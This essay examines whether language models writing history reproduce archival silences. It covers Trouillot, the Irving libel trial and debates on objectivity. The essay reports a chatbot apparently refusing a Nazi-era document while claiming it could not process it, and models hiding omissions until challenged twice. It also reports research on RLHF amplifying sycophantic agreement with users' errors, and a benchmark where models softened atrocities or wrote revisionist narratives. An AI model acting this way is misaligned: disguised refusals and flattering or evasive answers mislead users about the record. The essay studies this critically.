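# Can AI write history from archives without repeating what the archives leave out?

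## What is an archival silence, and how could an AI inherit one?

An archive is a body of records that an institution, a family or a community keeps. The word also covers the choices about what to keep and how to describe it. Historians base most of their accounts of the past on archives. Many historians, along with libraries and members of the public, now use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They use these models to transcribe, search and summarise old documents, and to write historical accounts from them. Some people hope that a model will be more reliable than a human historian because it has no career or country to serve. Whether it is depends partly on what the archives leave out and on how the model handles those gaps when it writes.

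Archivists call such a gap an archival silence. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines the term as a gap that comes from absent or distorted documentation, whether or not anyone intended it. This covers an event nobody wrote down, a file somebody burned, a box no one has catalogued, and a document on open shelves that historians pass over. *Archival Silences*, an international collection of essays by archivists and scholars, questions whether a word as gentle as "silence" suits destruction and concealment.

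### Why no archive is complete

The South African archivist Verne Harris described archives as offering "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of the past, a phrase quoted by Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) in their work on Dutch colonial records. Most of what happens leaves no written trace, many traces perish, and archivists can collect only part of what survives. Archivists at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi admit that they choose what looks significant, with limited money and imperfect judgement, and that they inherit their predecessors' mistakes. They add that families who move often to find work or escape danger are more likely to lose their papers than families with secure homes.

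Some silences result from ordinary bookkeeping. In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) gives the example of Caribbean plantation records, which under-report births among enslaved people. Infant mortality was so high that planters and overseers often did not record a baby until it had lived for some time, so many babies who died early were left out. They waited because it made sense for the accounts, not to conceal the births, which mattered a great deal to them as future labour.

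Cataloguing can add a silence that is not in the documents. The Dutch East India Company, which ran much of the Dutch trade in Asia, required the staff it sent there to make wills, and about 10,000 of these survive in the Dutch National Archives. In the nineteenth century, Dutch archivists indexed the wills by name. Luthra and colleagues report that the index lists only the European men who made wills. It omits their wives, who often made the wills jointly with them, and the local and enslaved people who appear in the wills as beneficiaries, housemates, concubines, creditors, debtors or property. A researcher who relied on the index would not have found these people, even though the wills name them.

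### Trouillot's four moments

Trouillot never used the exact phrase "archival silence", but archivists credit him with much of the idea. He argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered. One of his examples, a forgotten officer of the Haitian Revolution, illustrates all four.

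In August 1791 enslaved people in the north of Saint-Domingue, a French colony in the Caribbean, began the uprising that ended slavery there and led to the independence of Haiti in January 1804. Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born slave who probably came from the Congo, was commanding a rebel camp by that October and was a colonel by 1802, when Napoleon sent an army with secret instructions to restore slavery. The leading black generals, including Henry Christophe, surrendered and fought for the French for some months. Sans Souci submitted for less than a month, then took most of his troops back into rebellion. The French commander wrote to Napoleon that he had lost 400 men on 15 September, in a single day of the offensive against Sans Souci. When the generals turned against the French that autumn, Sans Souci refused to take orders from men who had served them. Christophe invited him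 to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers killed him with bayonets. Christophe later became king of northern Haiti and built a palace that he named Sans Souci.

Little was recorded about Sans Souci in the first place. Gros, a minor French official whom the rebels had captured, spent one night in his camp and described him as a black slave and "a very bad lot". Nearly all the written records of the revolution are in French. Christophe commissioned a royal portrait from a British painter, but no image of Sans Souci is known.

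Donatien Rochambeau, the last commander of the French expedition, preserved papers that the University of Florida later acquired through Sotheby's. There is no record of how the auction house got them. Trouillot counted more than fifty entries for Philibert Fressinet, a French general he considers a fairly minor figure in the campaign. He counted eleven for Christophe and one for Sans Souci, who had forced both the French and the black generals to change their tactics.

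At the third moment, retrieval, historians neglected facts that were already available. Published books had recorded Sans Souci's rank and his early part in the uprising since the late eighteenth century, yet historians mostly mentioned him in passing, often without a rank, an origin or even a first name. Trouillot reconstructed the story using only sources that exist in multiple copies. He gave the war among the revolutionaries its own narrative, whereas earlier writers had treated it as part of the war against France. He doubted that impartiality would have helped much. Even if a "recording angel" with no stake in the story had noted everything, he argued, some facts would still appear in later accounts more often than others.

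At the last of these moments, when significance is assigned, the colonel nearly disappeared from history. Jonathan Brown, an American physician who visited Haiti about a decade after Christophe's death, wrote that the king had taken the palace's name from Frederick the Great's Sans Souci at Potsdam. Hubert Cole, a biographer of Christophe, knew that the king had murdered a man called Sans Souci but still traced the name to Potsdam. Haitian historians had their own reason to pass over the killing, since it spoiled a national epic. Trouillot thinks Christophe chose the name to symbolically absorb his dead enemy, and he points to a 1786 map that shows the place of the killing next to the plantation where the palace later stood. That evidence is circumstantial, but his argument about the records does not depend on it.

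Trouillot warned that the four moments overlap in real time and that no single history passes through them in order. He separated them because silences differ in origin, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Finding new documents helps where the known sources are thin, but it would not have been enough for Sans Souci, whose rank and early role were already in print. Trouillot thought that constantly widening the evidence was useful and necessary, but not enough to make a better history. For the same reason, more scanning and larger models may not close the gaps by themselves.

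### Reading records for what they omit

One way historians work with such records is to read them "against the grain", searching official papers for traces of people whom officials ignored or misdescribed. In *Colonial Archives and the Arts of Governance*, Ann Laura Stoler (2002) objected that historians were doing this before they understood the grain. She argued that they should study the archive itself as well as search it for facts, asking which categories officials used, what they repeated, and what they consistently omitted or got wrong.

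Stoler studies the archive of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Young men of mixed descent, barred from rising in the civil service, copied its documents by hand, and their superiors called them "copy machines". In *The Pulse of the Archive*, a chapter of her 2009 book, Stoler notes that these clerks had no right to sign what they wrote. A native informant might leave only a few words of Malay in a file. But the files are also full of failed schemes, rumours and frightened guesses about revolts. Because they record what officials feared as well as what they knew, Stoler resists treating them simply as a biased version of events.

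Marisa Fuentes, a historian of slavery in Barbados, faced a harder problem, which she described to Emily Owens in the interview *Enslaved Women, Violence, and the Archive*. She wanted to write about black women, but none appears in any surviving document of the court case she was studying. The case set two groups of white men against each other over a white woman's adultery and a possible attempted murder. The accused was an enslaved boy who had dressed as a black woman. Fuentes reasoned that the disguise made sense because black women, enslaved and free, could be out in town at night without attracting notice. Their presence had shaped what everyone else in the story could do. She calls this reading "along the bias grain", after the way linen stretches when a tailor cuts it diagonally. She stretches the document but keeps to the story it contains and does not invent events. The method depends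 on the historian knowing from other sources that enslaved women made up a majority of the town's population, and therefore finding their absence from the file strange.

### How a language model learns

A language model has no such starting point. Its developers collect an enormous quantity of text, the training data, and cut it into short pieces, roughly words and parts of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The training program compares this with the piece that actually follows and shifts the numbers slightly so that the right answer becomes more probable. It does this again and again across the whole collection. In symbols, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

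−Σ log p(next piece | preceding text)

The sum has one term for each piece of training text. If the passages are the same length, fifty about a general contribute about fifty times as much to the sum as one about a colonel. The ratio is never exact, because developers remove duplicates and give some sources extra weight. A person nobody wrote about contributes nothing, and no step of the calculation detects that they are missing.

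Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it responds usefully to requests. This stage introduces new human choices about what a good answer looks like and which requests the model should refuse.

*Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025) illustrates how a model's answers depend on its sources. A model trained on speeches from Democratic conventions will answer questions about cities or national security very differently from one trained on speeches from Republican conventions. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) makes the more general point that training data is itself an archive. Someone decided what was worth recording, what to digitise and which institutions to trust, and in Waddington's judgement those decisions were overwhelmingly Western and English-speaking.

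The comparison between training data and an archive has limits. Todd Fine, in *Surveillance of the Past in the AI Archive*, also sees language models as a compressed archive, but points out that forums and social media carry a wider range of people than institutional archives ever did. A poor person's complaint that would never have reached a manuscript library may therefore reach a model. Training data also lacks a catalogue, which even a bad archive usually has. A historian who distrusts the index to the Dutch wills can go back to the wills, but a user who distrusts a model's answer can't go back to the text behind it, and neither can the model, because it has no access to its training data.

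### Three ways a model can write history

How much the training data matters depends on how the model works. In recall, it answers from what it absorbed in training, without consulting a document. Jim Clifford (2026), in *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, tested this with Anthropic's model Fable. He asked it why the Labour Group won the 1898 election in West Ham, on the edge of London, a subject he has written a book about. Fable produced a fluent version of the standard explanation, based on new unionism, the strikes of 1889 and municipal socialism. It missed the book's central argument, that a water shortage had shaped the result. It did suggest that something environmental might have played a part, but named flooding instead of drought.

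The model can also work from documents that someone gives it. When Clifford supplied the book, Fable summarised the argument within minutes and objected that a party campaigning for public control of gas and water had already won the London County Council election five months before the shortage began. Neither peer reviewers nor book reviewers had raised this objection. Some archives now supply documents to the model automatically. In a step called retrieval, a program searches the archive's index for records that match a question and passes them to the model, which answers from them and cites them. A chatbot that works this way on one institution's records is called an archive assistant. Finn and Khosrowi (2026) stress in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* that such an assistant can reach only what the archive has digitised, which may be a small part of its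 holdings.

The third way is to let the model work as an agent that finds its own sources. It searches the web, downloads open scholarship and datasets, writes and runs code to analyse them, and keeps notes from one session to the next. An agent can investigate a gap that would stop a model working from a fixed set of documents, but it still cannot read records that exist only in physical form.

In practice the three mix. Clifford had spent almost a year extracting data from the Colonial Office List, a yearly directory of British officials, and struggled to follow individuals from one colony to another. Before looking at the data, Fable suggested using the short biographies at the back of the volumes, which Clifford had never noticed. Here recall from training data pointed a historian to a neglected source, so training data does not always reinforce silences.

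### Repeating, deepening, creating and hiding

People who say that AI "reproduces the silences of the archive" may mean any of four things. To see how these differ, suppose a model writes a history of the French campaign from the Rochambeau papers alone.

- It **repeats** a silence if it mentions Sans Souci about once for every fifty mentions of Fressinet, as the papers do.
- It **deepens** the silence if it drops him altogether because a single entry looks too slight to use.
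- It **creates** a silence if it leaves out Fressinet, whom the papers cover amply.
- It **hides** a silence if it presents the result as the history of the campaign, without a word about whose papers these were or how unevenly they cover the people in them.

Repetition is easiest to see in models trained only on old texts. *TimeCapsule* (2026) restricted a model's training data to a past period and found that the model preserved that period's prejudices about empire and gender. The paper considers this honest, because ordinary models imitate nineteenth-century prose while adding modern ideas. Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack take the opposite view of talkie, a model trained only on English-language print from before 1931. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary of their critique, they object that its sources come mostly from white, male, elite writers and that its bigoted answers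 pass for historical truth. Much of this dispute is about labelling. It is reasonable to build a model of what the classes with access to print wrote in 1930, as long as nobody mistakes it for a picture of society as a whole at that time.

A rule that sounds like good scholarship, such as asserting only what many sources support, can deepen an archival silence. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) argues that treating the availability of records as a stand-in for truth further silences poorly documented people, because their stories will always look under-evidenced beside official ones. A developer who trains a model to follow such a rule would deepen the silence without meaning to. Loosening the rule risks fabrication, which means stating something that no source contains.

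Waddington's best-known test was to ask four leading models, in June 2025, to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practice entirely, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. Waddington regards the silence as inherited. But mainstream environmental scholarship covers Indigenous practice at length, and the models supplied the missing material when challenged, so they had learned it but omitted it from their first answers. Five answers to one question are too few to show how often this happens.

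Waddington gives a clearer example of a newly created silence. The record of Hitler's conference with his commanders on 23 November 1939 survives, and Waddington uploaded it to a chatbot. The system identified the title and date, then stopped and returned a message that it could not process the document. Waddington reads this as a refusal presented as an inability, which is plausible, though the system gave no reason. Whatever the cause, the gap arose in the model, since the archive had kept the document and the historian had found it.

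Hiding a silence is separate from the other three, though it can accompany any of them. A historian who writes that the French commander's papers contain a single entry on Sans Souci has repeated a silence without hiding it. Models differ in whether they hide what is disputed or missing. Clifford asked several of them a loaded question about how growing violence on cotton plantations had helped to modernise the American economy. Most, including Google's Gemini Pro 3.1, gave one historian's argument as settled fact. Fable began by saying that the argument was contested and who had challenged it. But that dispute was in print, with named people on both sides. The forestry answers gave no sign that anything was missing. They were detailed and well organised, and it took someone who already knew about Indigenous practice to notice its absence. When Waddington asked why it was missing, the models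 apologised and added it without explaining the omission. They explained it only when challenged a second time.

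## Does having no personal stake make an AI historian more reliable?

When the European Parliament launched a chatbot for its archives, one commenter on LinkedIn welcomed history that was "not filtered, not opinionated" and no longer depended on "some out of reach person" to tell it. Finn and Khosrowi quote the comment as an example of misplaced confidence. There is a reasonable argument behind it, though, which rests on three premises:

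1. Historians' interests distort the histories they write.
2. A language model has no career, nation or patron, so it lacks those interests.
3. Nothing equally distorting takes their place.

If all three hold, a model's history should be more reliable than an equally skilled human's. The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that a historian's interests do nothing to keep the history accurate.

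### A historian who bent the evidence

The first premise is true of some historians. David Irving wrote more than thirty books, most about the Second World War, and some came from respected publishers and earned good reviews. In *Denying the Holocaust*, the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called him a Holocaust denier who bent evidence to fit his politics. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel in London, and the defendants set out to prove that she was right. Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, spent eighteen months examining Irving's books and speeches with the help of two doctoral students, and gave the court a 740-page report.

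The judge found for Lipstadt in April 2000. Gray, in *Trial Judgement*, describes how Irving handled a supposed German order of the day, which suggested that the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945 might have killed 250,000 people. The genuine order gave a figure of 25,000. Irving had called the supposed order spurious in 1963, before he had seen a copy. He obtained one in 1964, and a Dresden archivist warned him it was an obvious forgery, but he told the Provost of Coventry Cathedral that he had no doubt it was authentic. The man whose copy it was then said he could not vouch for it, but Irving printed it without reservation in a 1966 edition of his book on Dresden.

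Irving was much more skeptical of documents that did not suit him. He dismissed a 1943 letter about the capacity of the ovens at Auschwitz as a forgery, but Gray saw little reason to doubt it. He distrusted camp survivors while readily believing Hitler's adjutants. When asked why he had left out a witness's testimony about Hitler's 1924 trial, he said it was too long, though it ran to no more than five pages.

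The defence had to show that Irving had misrepresented the record deliberately, not just that he was wrong. Gray allowed that some errors might be mistakes, such as reading *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews") in Himmler's telephone log, and he rejected a few of the criticisms. But he had seen no misreading that counted against Hitler. Evans concluded that the errors must have been deliberate, because careless ones would have helped and hurt Irving's argument at random, and these all helped it.

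### Errors that need no motive

The pattern was so damaging because it was unlikely to arise by chance. If a careless error is as likely to harm Hitler's reputation as to help it, the chance that ten independent errors all help it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But errors from a common source are not independent, and they also favour the same side, even if nobody intends them to. Gray could rule out an innocent common cause because he had evidence beyond the pattern, including Irving's double standards, unconvincing explanations and political speeches. A model trained mostly on one side's account of a war could fail Evans's test as badly as Irving did without having any motive.

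Human historians can also make serious mistakes without having a personal stake in the answer. Hugh Trevor-Roper, an eminent British historian, accused David Irving of seizing on small and dubious scraps of evidence. Yet in 1963 he had declared that there was little or no African history to teach, only "the history of the Europeans in Africa". In *Facts or Fictions*, Maza connects this view to a long-standing European habit of treating societies without written records as places without a history. Trevor-Roper may have had prejudices of his own, but a scholar with no prejudice, patron or political cause would have reached the same conclusion by counting only written records as evidence.

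According to Maza, many American historians, perhaps most, believed from the 1880s to the middle of the twentieth century that they could study the past free of personal bias. Nearly all of those at leading universities were white Protestant men from well-off families. Few colleagues were in a position to challenge the assumptions these men shared, which made it easier for them to believe they had none. In the 1920s and 1930s, professors who recommended brilliant young Jewish historians for jobs still assured their correspondents that a candidate had none of the "offensive traits" that some people associated with Jews.

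So the first premise is true but covers only part of the problem. Removing motives would prevent the kind of distortion Irving practised, but it would not recover the babies missing from the plantation records Trouillot discusses, or anyone whom a rule of evidence excludes.

### The historian who tries to disappear

People hoped for an author without a self long before computers existed. In the preface to his first book, in 1824, the German historian Leopold von Ranke declined the grand tasks of judging the past and instructing the present. He wrote that the book "seeks only to show what actually happened" (*Excerpts from Selected Works*). Scholars still argue about the German phrase, *wie es eigentlich gewesen*. Evans (*In Defence of History*) prefers "how it essentially was" because he thinks Ranke wanted to grasp the inner being of the past as well as collect facts. Wimmer (*The Last Judgment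 before the Last*, 2021) thinks "essentially" reads far too much into the phrase. Wimmer also reports that Ranke equated objectivity with impartiality and aspired to see everything from nowhere, though he believed that only God knew the history of the world as a whole.

Ranke's impartiality did not broaden his view, since a historian can be fair to the French and the Spanish and still say very little about anyone else. In the same preface, he confines the book to the Latin and Germanic peoples, whose history he considered the heart of all modern history. Its sources are memoirs, diaries, letters, ambassadors' reports and eyewitness accounts, so it depends heavily on people who could write or whose words someone thought worth writing down. Thirty years later, he told an audience that most of humanity was still at its "very starting point".

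Even in Ranke's time, not all historians accepted the ideal of impartiality. *Method and Meaning* (Kinzel, 2020) contrasts him with Johann Gustav Droysen, who took the opposite side on impartiality and political engagement. Appeals to impartiality could also serve an interest. Professors in nineteenth-century Germany taught their students to be impartial and critical. According to *Historians' Virtues* (Paul, 2022), they kept women and Catholics out of the profession by declaring them incapable of learning these habits.

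Scientists of the same period tried to remove themselves more literally, by replacing the observer's judgement with a procedure or machine that would record nature without interference. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this mechanical objectivity in *Objectivity* (2007). They give the example of Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who spent years drawing the splashes made by falling drops. He watched each splash by the light of a brief flash and drew what he had seen, and the splashes he published were symmetrical. In 1894 he managed to photograph splashes, and the photographs showed that they were not symmetrical. When he went back to his original drawings, he found many irregular splashes that he had set aside as accidents while looking for the perfect form.

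Worthington had no patron to please, yet he left irregularities out of his drawings of splashes, and photographs later revealed the error. A camera pointed at a drop records that drop, but a language model answering from recall has no such connection to the events it describes. If it had learned from Worthington's published drawings, it would produce symmetrical splashes. Daston and Galison add that in the twentieth century many scientists came to think that even mechanical images, such as X-rays, needed a trained eye to interpret them.

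Peter Novick's *That Noble Dream* (1988) traced the rise and decline of the ideal of objectivity among American historians. As Maza quotes him, the ideal held that the past is real, that true statements correspond to it, and that the knower is sharply separate from the known, and fact from value. Novick considered it unrealistic, and many working historians had already given up the strict version. Morison, an American naval historian, thought complete objectivity was unattainable because historians' values affect which facts they select, but he still expected them to be honest about what they found.

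Thomas Haskell, another American historian, replied that Novick had confused objectivity with neutrality, which means taking no side. For Haskell, objectivity is the ability to step back from one's own convictions and take a rival view seriously enough to be changed by it, so a committed socialist or a devout Catholic can be objective without giving up the commitment. Haskell thought Novick's own book met this standard even though Novick dismissed it. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Reluctant Historian* (2013), Haskell calls this an ascetic discipline that requires a person to abandon wishful thinking, accept bad news and drop pleasing interpretations that fail basic tests of evidence and logic.

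The post's author learned this as a graduate student, after reading Michael Kazin's sympathetic account of young radicals who made a hero of Ho Chi Minh and writing a furious summary of the book. The professor asked for a rewrite in more measured prose, with closer attention to Kazin's argument. The student could keep their opinion about the Vietnam War but had to describe the argument fairly.

Haskell's distinction seriously weakens the argument from disinterest, because having no side doesn't make anyone good at weighing evidence. The Nation's *History and the Holocaust* says of Irving that his problem "isn't detachment, it is dishonesty". The distinction also supports the case for a model. If an author must drop an attractive interpretation when the evidence goes against it, it may not matter whether doing so hurts. First Things' *Tradition and Creativity in the Writing of History* describes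 the historian as someone who suppresses their personality to bring the dead to life. A model has no comparable self to suppress, but people can test whether it achieves what the suppression was meant to achieve. When Fable objected to the argument of Clifford's book, it did what Haskell asks of a critic, with no friendship or career to make it hold back.

### Having no interests and serving none

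A model has no personal stake in the narrow sense that it draws no salary and will never apply for a professorship. But the copy clerks Stoler describes in the Dutch East Indies also had little personal stake in what the papers said, and their copies still served the colonial government. Whose interests affected a text matters more to a reader than whether its author has any, and a model's text reflects choices by its developers and, often, the wishes of the person asking.

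That already casts doubt on the third premise, and other things could also take the place of the historian's interests, such as the uneven record a model learns from or a method that nobody can see. Marnie Hughes-Warrington, a historian who wrote *Artificial Historians*, argues that AI systems already produce most of the histories made each day worldwide. According to *The rise of 'artificial historians'*, her publisher's announcement of the book, she worries that these systems do not disclose how they select and weight their sources, whereas historians are supposed to make their methods visible so that others can contest them. She describes historical claims as "partially grounded", meaning that they point to evidence outside themselves and are open to testing. Testing is difficult when a fluent answer gives readers no visible way to trace its evidence.

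She also reports that AI platforms tend to give similar, conventional answers to questions about world history. That may matter more than how biased any single answer is. Suppose that n historians each estimate the death toll of a massacre, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that ρ measures how strongly those errors are correlated. The variance of the error in their average is then:

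σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

If twenty historians make unrelated errors of equal variance, averaging their estimates cuts the variance to 5% of a single historian's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 52.5%, and adding more historians can never bring it below half. Historical interpretation rarely involves averaging numbers, but shared blind spots cause the same problem. A French historian and a Haitian historian may each be partisan about the war in Saint-Domingue, but a reader can check one account against the other. Twenty answers from one model all reflect the same training, and different models have learned from much of the same text. If most new histories come from a few such systems, a modest bias that they all share could do more harm than larger biases in different directions.

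This doesn't prove that models are less reliable than historians. A model might well give the fairer account of a subject where scholars are bitterly partisan and the literature is large. But the third premise has to be tested one subject at a time, and a model's lack of motive isn't enough to show whether the premise holds.

### What a stake is good for

The weakest part of the argument is its unstated assumption that a historian's interests never help. Historians put their names to their work, and they can lose jobs and readers if they become known for carelessness. David Irving lost his standing among historians and his access to newspapers and broadcasters. Moment's *David Irving Sticks to His Script* reports that the verdict bankrupted him and ended his career as a historian.

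But the judgment that punished Irving came thirty-four years after the edition that reproduced the forged order. Fear of losing a reputation deters a dishonest historian only if the loss, multiplied by the chance of being caught, outweighs the gain, and for most of Irving's career that chance was small. Few reviewers had time to follow his footnotes into German archives, and the investigation that did so took place only because he sued. Concern for reputation can also make people cling to their mistakes. Irving admitted in court that the Nazis had systematically shot Jews in the East and that Hitler had approved, then partly withdrew the admission.

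An AI arguably needs no deterrent against lying, because it has nothing to gain from it. But much bad history comes from not bothering to check, and fear of embarrassment is one reason historians go back to the archive. A model checks if its training or instructions lead it to, and it can then check every footnote in a long book without getting bored, so it may do better than a historian with a deadline. The company behind it also has a reputation to protect, but is unlikely to lose many customers over errors or omissions about an obscure historical figure.

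People can also question a historian. Irving, who represented himself, cross-examined Evans for 28 hours, and the Jewish Journal reported that he accused Evans of attacking him out of personal dislike. Evans replied that he had known little of Irving's work beforehand and had thought him a sound historian. The court could weigh both the accusation and the answer. *Past Imperfect*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that Gray judged Irving by what an "objective historian" would have done, a standard that had no legal precedent and that Gray took from Evans's report. Irving's excuses counted against him because they revealed something about how he had worked.

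A model can also generate an explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Finn and Khosrowi point out that readers can allow for a human author's beliefs and intellectual background, while it is much harder to tell why a chatbot favoured some documents over others. But researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the nationality of the victims, and measure how the answers differ, which would be impractical with a human historian.

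A personal stake can also lead historians to look for what others have missed. Maza describes how, after 1945, the sons of janitors and clerks entered the American historical profession and took up the history of working people. From the 1970s, women and African-American scholars argued openly that their own experience affected what they studied and how. A few black studies programmes even faced demands to hire only black instructors. Even so, the corrections came largely from people with a different stake in the past, and the earlier ideal of having no stake had not produced them. Marisa Fuentes found black women's absence from a Barbados court file strange partly because she had gone there to write about them.

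### What it could mean to trust a model

People talk about trusting both people and equipment, but philosophers usually separate the two. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), treated trust as reliance on another person's goodwill, which leaves the truster open to betrayal. She mentioned Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Later philosophers explained the difference in other ways. Richard Holton linked trust to a readiness to feel betrayed, and Katherine Hawley described it as relying on someone to keep a commitment that one believes they have made.

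By any of these accounts, most people would class a language model with the clock. It may be extremely dependable, but it is doubtful at best that a model can make a commitment or bear anyone goodwill. Calling a model trustworthy can then mean that it has a good record on a particular kind of task and that someone has checked it. A model's good record at transcribing Dutch wills is no reason to rely on it to judge which people in them mattered.

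An early argument about where that line falls came in 1992, when the *Sunday Times* paid Irving to work on newly discovered diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. According to Lipstadt's account, which Gray reproduces, the editor defended the choice by saying that the paper was using Irving only as a "transcribing technician". Peter Pulzer, a politics professor at Oxford, answered that anyone who hired a man to edit documents that others had not seen "took on the whole man". The editor thought he was relying on a skill, but Pulzer saw that readers who could not check the diaries would have to trust whoever chose and translated the passages. Readers of a machine-written history are in a similar position, except that a machine rather than a person has selected the material. If they are to trust anyone, it has to be the people who built the system, or a historian who has checked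 the result and signed it.

In *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future*, Nils Gilman, a historian of ideas, makes one of the better cases for using AI, and it doesn't depend on AI being disinterested. In 1995 he was planning to spend a year or more paging through fifty years of journals for a dissertation on modernisation theory, an account of how poor countries develop. Then JSTOR, a searchable archive of academic journals, appeared. Within days he could see that the real debate was in sociology and political science, although the theory's most famous advocate was an economist. He concedes that he lost the context and the lucky finds that come from reading journals cover to cover. But he spent the months he saved reading about postwar American liberalism, which gave him the central argument of his book.

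Gilman expects language models to do the same on a larger scale. They could map who influenced whom across thousands of letters and draft a first hypothesis for a historian to challenge and rewrite. He thinks most records will never be digitised, so historians will spend more of their time in physical archives, finding material that models cannot reach. He also thinks the profession has worse problems, such as the collapse of research funding. The lack of funding is a good reason not to compare a model with an ideal historian who has unlimited time, since for many collections the realistic alternative is that nobody reads them.

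The comparison with JSTOR is weaker for drafting. A keyword search returns a list, and Gilman could open each article and see what the count was based on. A model's summary of a thousand letters already emphasizes some over others, and a historian who starts from the draft may never open the rest. Gilman trusts good historians to challenge the draft, and many will, but the LinkedIn commenter was looking forward to doing without the historian. Even Gilman's own example, which begins with the letters of "a dozen key figures" of the Harlem Renaissance, requires a person to choose those twelve before the model starts.

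## Whose wishes do the models serve instead?

A language model may have no career or country to protect, but other people's wishes still affect what it writes. Developers train models partly on which answers users prefer. They also decide what a model should refuse to discuss, and some governments direct those decisions. Both pressures can change a historical account even if the archive it came from stays the same.

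### How training can reward agreement

The standard way to train a model on ratings of its answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices according to a formula:

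P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the probability is 1/2, so raters are expected to split evenly. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to write high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how much it changes from the original model.

Truth affects the scores only as far as the raters recognise and reward it. Suppose a user writes that bad weather alone caused a famine, but the records show that the government also seized grain. One answer politely agrees and another corrects the mistake. The raters know little about the famine, and 55% of them choose the answer that agrees. To match their choices, the reward model must score that answer about 0.2 higher, which is ln(0.55/0.45).

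The last stage of training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. If the model originally agreed half the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. With β at 1, the model agrees 55% of the time, as the raters would like. With β at 5, it agrees 73% of the time, and with β at 10, 88%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. They also measured how often real reward models give higher scores to sycophantic answers, which agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

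They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Where the scores favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic. But on most of the questions the scores favoured correction, and choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be truthful, so preference training doesn't inevitably produce flattery.

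Their mathematics also suggests which historical mistakes this training is most likely to reinforce. The size of the change depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model would have agreed with the user's mistake before training. If the model reliably gets a fact right, p is close to 0 and training changes little, so a user who insists that Napoleon won at Waterloo will probably not get it to agree. If the mistake is about an obscure colonial revolt, p is more likely to be near 0.5, where training can increase agreement most. Raters are also less likely to spot that mistake, and Shapira and colleagues note that a rater who shares a misconception may prefer the answer that confirms it. They did not test obscure history, but if the same mechanism operates there, sycophancy will do the most harm on the least documented subjects.

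### Asking for the false version

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, the largest test of how models handle distorted history. The dataset covers 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. It pairs a factual account of each event, based on mainstream scholarship, with a revisionist narrative, meaning a documented distortion that a state or movement has promoted. One entry covers the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, in the Urals, which spread radiation over villages that the authorities then evacuated. Soviet officials kept quiet about the explosion or called it a small industrial accident.

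The researchers used a language model to turn each event into eleven kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a fact check, a museum label and a social media post. Five models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models compared each answer with both accounts and voted on whether it was closer to the factual one. The researchers then repeated the test with requests that explicitly asked for the revisionist version. The table shows the share of answers that most judges did not place closer to the factual account.

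| Model | Neutral request | Revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When requests were neutral, only 0.8% to 4.2% of each model's non-factual answers presented the revisionist narrative as the truth. More often, the models toned down the worst facts or treated the two accounts as equally credible. Ortu and colleagues cite an answer that describes a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Such softening made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers, and it is hard to catch because every sentence may be technically true. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches were inaccurate most often, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the most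 accurate.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. One judge put GPT-4.1-mini's neutral rate at 8.3% and another at 28.2%. About a quarter of the scores for Qwen's non-factual answers were in a category for answers that admit the core facts but hedge or contain small errors. A request for debate arguments invites both sides, so a balanced answer is not clearly a failure. The request for a museum label about Kyshtym described the accident only as "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, and a model responded with an invented dam burst that killed hundreds of people. This fabrication is stronger evidence about the model's recall than about its willingness to repeat Soviet propaganda. Five people also rated a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

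The dataset also has gaps. No professional historians helped to compile it, most of the sources are Western or in English, and seven countries supply 84.2% of the events. Iran has the highest rate of non-factual answers of any country, but that rate is based on a single event. The five models were mid-sized and are now well behind the best systems.

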